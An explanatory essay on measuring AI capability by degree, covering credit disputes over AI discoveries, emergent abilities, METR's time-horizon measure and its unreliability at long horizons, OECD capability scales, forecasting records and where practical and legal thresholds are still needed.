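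On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry. Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI says that those without them could contain errors.

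One day later, nobody outside the company could have checked more than a small part of the collection. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, checking all of it would take about 28 years of work. Lean greatly reduces this work, because it lets a computer confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. But a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the result claimed in the title. A mistake in one definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept the proof.

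It is therefore too early to say how many of the 722 results are correct, how many are new, and how many are interesting. Computers can help most with checking correctness. Checking whether a result is new means searching the literature, as Weil found out, and mathematicians may take years to decide which results matter to them.

### Disputes over credit in science

In the laboratory sciences, people often disagree about how much a model contributed. In February 2025 Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language-model agents, had taken two days to produce an explanation that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had taken years to reach. The team wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA get into so many species of bacteria. The system's explanation, that the pieces take tails from different viruses, matched the team's unpublished conclusion. *New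 Scientist* later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. The remaining step combined known facts, but it was correct and might have been useful to the team some years earlier.

A similar dispute began in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true, because "helped discover" can mean many things. To find out what Claude added, someone independent would have to compare the researchers' prompts with Claude's answers and check which parts of those answers were confirmed in the laboratory.

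When AI agents do most of the research themselves, the results have so far been less impressive. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

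Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. The judges were not neutral, since they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, but they were also the people best able to notice a weak experiment. The result fits the Stanford study, in which plausible ideas did worse once other researchers could see the results. The agents also wrote and ran working code for questions they had not seen before, which does not fit the claim that AI merely retrieves text.

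### Who chose the problem, and who saw that it mattered?

In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, claims that scientists' role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That is still a substantial role, and the division of work between scientists and AI varied across the cases above.

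| Case | Who chose the problem | Who checked the result | Who decided it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 multiplications | DeepMind researchers | A scoring program, then outside mathematicians | Mathematicians, long before AlphaEvolve |
| Construction for every size | Georgiev and colleagues | Deep Think, AlphaProof and Lean | Georgiev and colleagues |
| Stanford project ideas | The model, within seven topics set by people | 43 researchers and the reviewers of their papers | The reviewers |
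| AI-run NeurIPS projects | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | The same authors, who rejected both results |

People chose the problem, or at least the topic, every time. Felin and Holweg write that formulating a problem is an even higher form of intelligence than solving one, and point out that people supplied the goal for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. People also received the credit for AlphaFold, with half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry going to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

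But choosing a problem and solving it are separate achievements. Doctoral students often get their first problem from a supervisor, and they still get credit for the discovery if they solve it. By the same standard, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme counts as a discovery even though people chose the problem. Students can later choose better problems themselves, however, and there is much less evidence that AI can do this well.

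In the 1980s, before language models, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about networks of points and lines. Mathematicians found some of them interesting enough to work on, and Fan Chung proved one in 1988. This reversed the usual division of labour, in which a person chooses the question and a program helps answer it. However, Fajtlowicz had to build in rules for discarding conjectures that were trivial or followed from known ones, so the program's selection partly reflected his own taste.

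Researchers could compare a modern model's taste with an expert's by collecting open questions from both, hiding where they came from, and checking five years later which ones led to further work. Immediate ratings would be quicker, but the Stanford studies show that early ratings can be misleading.

A result's importance also depends on what people want to understand. Epoch AI warns that someone might find a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications by using more computing power, without any mathematical insight. The method would work just as well, but mathematicians would still want to know why it exists.

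## Describing capability by degree instead of by fixed lines

AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, but when AI agents carried out two whole research projects, experts rejected both results. "AI can innovate" and "AI cannot innovate" each leave out one of these facts. Describing capability by degree means stating how well a particular system does on particular tasks, and that description can change gradually as systems improve. The way researchers score AI systems partly explains why abilities often seem to appear overnight, which some people cite as evidence that AI does not improve gradually.

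### Why gradual progress can look sudden

Small errors add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so a small improvement per step can greatly raise the final score. Suppose testers accept a 20-step answer only if every step is right. If a model's errors are independent, it will pass about 12 percent of the time with 90 percent accuracy per step (0.9²⁰) and about 82 percent of the time with 99 percent accuracy.

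| Accuracy per step | Fully correct, 5 steps | Fully correct, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge the popular idea that large language models have "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which nobody could have predicted from the small models' scores. One example was adding four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, the smaller models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero, and the largest did much better.

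Schaeffer and colleagues kept the models' answers and changed the scoring. When they counted how many digits were wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on many more sums and found that even the smallest was right more often than chance. A short test can miss this, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90 percent of the time.

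On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a strict enough scoring rule to make image-processing networks appear to leap in ability.

They admit that mistakes are not really independent. Several researchers have also replied that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On two collections of exam questions, performance began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same happened when the researchers gave partial credit based on the probability a model assigned to the right answer.

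*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both views. When models share a design and training data but start from different random numbers, some show a leap at a certain size while others improve steadily. The chance that a model learns a skill may therefore rise smoothly with size, even though each model either learns it or doesn't. The researchers tested this on small models and on partly reset language models, because training many large ones from scratch would cost too much.

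A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task. A bank total with one wrong digit is wrong, so a strict score that credits only fully correct answers is the right one for deciding whether to use a system, but it is a poor guide to how close the system is to being useful. Someone who tested a model at 80 percent accuracy per step and saw it fail the whole task 99 times out of 100 would have been right not to rely on it, but could easily have misjudged what the next year's model would do.

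### Frontiers, levels and demands

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 realistic tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more tasks than those without it and worked about 25 percent faster. The researchers chose another task, a business case with misleading figures, because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on that task.

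The two kinds of task looked about equally hard for a person. An uneven frontier is a problem in practice because users cannot tell from human experience where a model will fail. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and a current model would probably solve this case but may fail at something else that looks just as easy.

Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which compares systems with skilled adults.

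| Level | Standard | Example on a single kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
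| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

The scheme rates breadth separately from performance. AlphaGo is at level 4 for one game, while the researchers put the ChatGPT of 2023 at level 1 as a general system. Using levels avoids arguing over whether a system "is" AGI, but it still requires judgement. A general system reaches a level if it meets the standard on most mental tasks, but the scheme doesn't list those tasks, so two people with different lists could put the same system at different levels.

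The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, rates AI on nine separate scales instead of giving it a single overall rating. In June 2025 it released a trial version of these scales, called the AI Capability Indicators, which more than 50 experts had helped develop over five years. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the OECD briefly describes what AI systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. At the launch, it put AI at level 3 for creativity and level 2 for social interaction.

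This is more useful than saying that creativity and social skills belong to humans, because readers can see from the description of the next level what AI would have to do to reach it. But five levels are coarse, so a system can improve a lot without moving up. Level 3 in creativity may not be as impressive as level 3 in vision, and averaging the nine ratings would be meaningless. The experts also drafted a scale for consciousness, which appears in an OECD technical report but not in the 2025 release.

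The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* names keeping the ratings up to date and linking the indicators to other uses as priorities for 2026. That year, the OECD published a measure of how closely AI's ratings match what each occupation requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the match is closest for office and administrative jobs. The OECD adds that the effect on those jobs will also depend on regulation, how firms organise work, and what people choose.

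Another approach is to rate the tasks first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of them to choose smaller and cheaper sets of test questions. According to that paper, the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. A question about why a character in a story misunderstood a letter might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 1 for quantitative reasoning.

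Once a model has answered many rated questions, researchers can see how its success rate falls as each demand rises. They then train a separate program to predict from the ratings whether the model will succeed at new questions, including those from new benchmarks. The ratings can also show that a supposed test of reasoning mostly tests knowledge.

Dell'Acqua's consultants needed a warning before they relied on a wrong answer, and these demand scales come closest to providing one. The predictions can still be wrong if a task is hard for a reason none of the scales covers, or if GPT-4o rates it inaccurately.

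### METR's time horizon

The best-known graded measure uses a single scale, time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" here means how long skilled people need for the task. The measurement works as follows:

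1. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task involves fixing a bug in a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task requires making a program for testing financial trades run much faster.
2. They timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, and combined the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, they used estimates.
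3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, with software marking every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and β is a number that describes how quickly success falls on longer tasks, then

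P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, which is why h is the 50 percent horizon.

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours and 49 minutes). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. For the formula to give 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, so β is about 0.585.

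| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each time the length of the task doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third, with no sudden drop at 4 hours and 49 minutes. "Opus 4.5 can do five-hour programming tasks" and "Opus 4.5 cannot reliably do half-hour programming tasks" are both reasonable summaries of the same curve, although the first sounds like a breakthrough and the second like a limit.

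These numbers measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so a model can be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate only those.

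The people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Models failed in all 30 attempts at this job, which could be counted as a five-minute job or a 90-minute job depending on whose time one uses.

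The 50 percent horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it had doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

### Why the recent numbers are unreliable

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and few of those were left for the best models. The revised set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the expanded set was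 already nearly saturated.

The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main developers admits he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online reduced the horizon to about seven hours. More surprisingly, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50 percent horizon to nine hours, even though this change could only improve its record.

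This is because the formula uses the same β for easy and hard tasks. A few careless failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve stays above 50 percent for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to more than two hours. The 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 may be too low for the same reason. In March 2026, METR also corrected an error that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

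The trend is more reliable than any single value, because a set of tasks that is too easy makes every model look better. Even if every measured horizon were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would delay each milestone by only one doubling time.

High reliability is even harder to measure. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98 percent and its 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

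### What a single number hides

A smooth curve can hide gaps in a model's abilities. A reader commented on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* that the model succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The curve predicts more success on the shorter group. The difference may be chance, since each group has few tasks, or the shorter tasks may have involved something that Opus 4.5 did badly.

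A horizon also averages over the tasks researchers chose, and METR's tasks are nearly all about software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. In a later note on limitations, METR reported that horizons for this kind of computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. The same note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

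Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes or having to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. However, models had improved about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half.

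In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He concludes that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The company data is imperfect because staff choose which tasks to give a model. Still, disagreeing about how much AI can do and how fast it is improving is more useful than arguing about whether it can do research at all.

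Another objection is that companies can game the measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks, whose topics are public. A company could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones, but knowing the topics may be enough. A different objection, from *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, is that the confidence intervals are too wide for the measure to clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously better model that came out 15 months later.

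METR responded to some of these problems on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where success is hard to check, a difference that a single time horizon would have hidden. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

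### "AI cannot do customer care", rewritten

Customer care includes many tasks, and the evidence on how well AI does them differs between tasks. Someone who says that AI cannot do customer care may still have a good reason, such as spending an hour with a chatbot that couldn't sort out a problem with a parcel. The table rewrites the claim for two of the tasks, orders and complaints. The evidence on orders comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that the software company Sierra released in 2024, and the evidence on complaints comes from the review of empathy studies by Howcroft and colleagues.

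| | Changing or returning an order | Answering a written complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow an online shop's rules and make the right change in its database | Reply to a patient who has complained about their care |
| Conditions | GPT-4o with the shop's software tools; another language model plays the customer | ChatGPT writes a reply to the complaint |
| Human comparison | None | Hospital staff who handle complaints |
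| Result | About 61% correct on one try | Raters found the AI's replies more empathic by 2.08 standard deviations |
| Reliability | Just under 25% of requests correct on all eight of eight tries | Unknown; an average does not show how often a reply makes things worse |
| Date | June 2024 | 2023 or 2024 |
| What would change the verdict | A model that handles real customers' requests correctly 99% of the time | Patients who prefer the staff's replies to their own complaints |

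The row on reliability suggests that GPT-4o's success depended on the request. If it had a 61 percent chance on every request, it would have handled a request correctly in all eight attempts only about 2 percent of the time. The real figure was far higher, so the model must have handled some requests almost every time and others rarely. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the sensible next step is to find out which requests it can handle.

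The date matters just as much, because later models have done much better on such tests. Anyone who cites the 2024 result as a limit of AI today is wrong, even though the result was correct. Human staff also break the rules and make mistakes, and without their error rate, which is left blank in the first column, nobody can say whether 61 percent, or 95 percent, is worse than what customers already get.

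A full profile would have more columns, including one for telephone calls with angry or frightened people and one for helping human staff. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied how AI assistance affected the work of 5,172 customer-support agents. Those who could see an AI's suggestions resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. This shows that AI can improve customer care, but not that it can do the job alone.

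In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. Both the announcement and the opposite conclusion, that AI had failed at customer service, treated the job as a single task.

If "care" means feeling something for the customer, none of these results bears on the claim.

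### Dates and probabilities instead of "never"

A profile describes the present. To make a claim about the future, someone who believes that AI will never take over customer care could instead give a 10 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, a large retailer will let software settle 95 percent of customers' requests without a person and see no rise in complaints. This forecast leaves room for error, and anyone can check it in 2031.

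If a forecaster gives each of fifty AI achievements a 10 percent chance, about five of them should happen. The forecaster is too skeptical about AI if twenty happen, and too optimistic if none do. A single result can't show whether 10 percent was a good estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

By this standard, the early AI researchers were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would begin to grow explosively in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, or by 2022 at the latest, and most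 people would say that this forecast was also wrong.

Muehlhauser also found that popular accounts exaggerate the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and others the reporter had interviewed complained of invented quotations. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. Many experts now say something similar.

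More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 percent by June 2022, but it was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025.

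Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate how fast it is improving. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt may have missed by less than it seems.

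The wording of a question can change forecasts as much as new evidence does. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and those forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should not come 69 years after the first. Forecasts that give a probability and a date are therefore unreliable if respondents don't clearly understand the event.

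None of this shows how often claims of limits fail, because nobody has counted all of them. The famous ones are famous partly because they failed so badly. People remember the astrophysicist who thought Go might take a century, but rarely the engineer who correctly said in 1985 that a computer would not translate novels well by 1990. "Never" claims are also hard to count because none can yet have been proved right. Muehlhauser notes a similar problem with optimistic forecasts. About 70 percent of those in a widely used collection came from three groups, so the collection is not a fair sample of what people believed.

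A proper count would start with a random sample of old newspapers and journals. Researchers would write down every claim about what machines would not be able to do by a given date, and only then check which claims were correct. They would probably find many dull, correct claims that no history of AI mentions.

### Where people still need a line

An AI system's reliability can improve gradually, but anyone who uses it eventually has to decide whether it is reliable enough for a given task. Suppose a shop saves £5 each time software handles a refund correctly and loses £100 each time it makes a mistake. The shop breaks even if the software is right 95.2 percent of the time, because 0.952 × £5 is about equal to 0.048 × £100, and it would switch to the software once reliability passed that point. If a mistake costs only £20, 80 percent is enough. METR's note says that some tasks are worth automating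 only above 98 percent. By the same calculation, a mistake on those tasks costs at least 49 times as much as a success saves.

Laws also need lines, because people have to know whether a rule applies to them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model just below that figure is hardly less capable than one just above it, and researchers could argue for a slightly different number. But a company can calculate the total before it releases a model and know whether the presumption applies, which it could not know if the law covered only models that were "too powerful".

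Safety thresholds are harder to apply when they refer to capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks from her reading of METR's report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough for people to disagree. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published, because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

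Thresholds are still useful despite this uncertainty. Engineers don't know exactly when a bridge will collapse either, so they set its weight limit well below their best estimate. A safety policy can do the same by requiring action when the top of the estimated capability range crosses the threshold, rather than the middle. The policy should also specify who makes the estimate and who gets to see the evidence, since a company that judges its own models has an interest in the result.

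Some rules do not depend on capability. The AI Act bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or at school. Greater accuracy would not make such a system legal, and a worker might find an accurate one even more intrusive. Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists also did not depend on how capable they were. Experiments can show what people would gain or lose under such a rule, but voters and lawmakers still have to decide whether to adopt it.

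The same is true of responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A more reliable chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but the airline would still have to pay for them.
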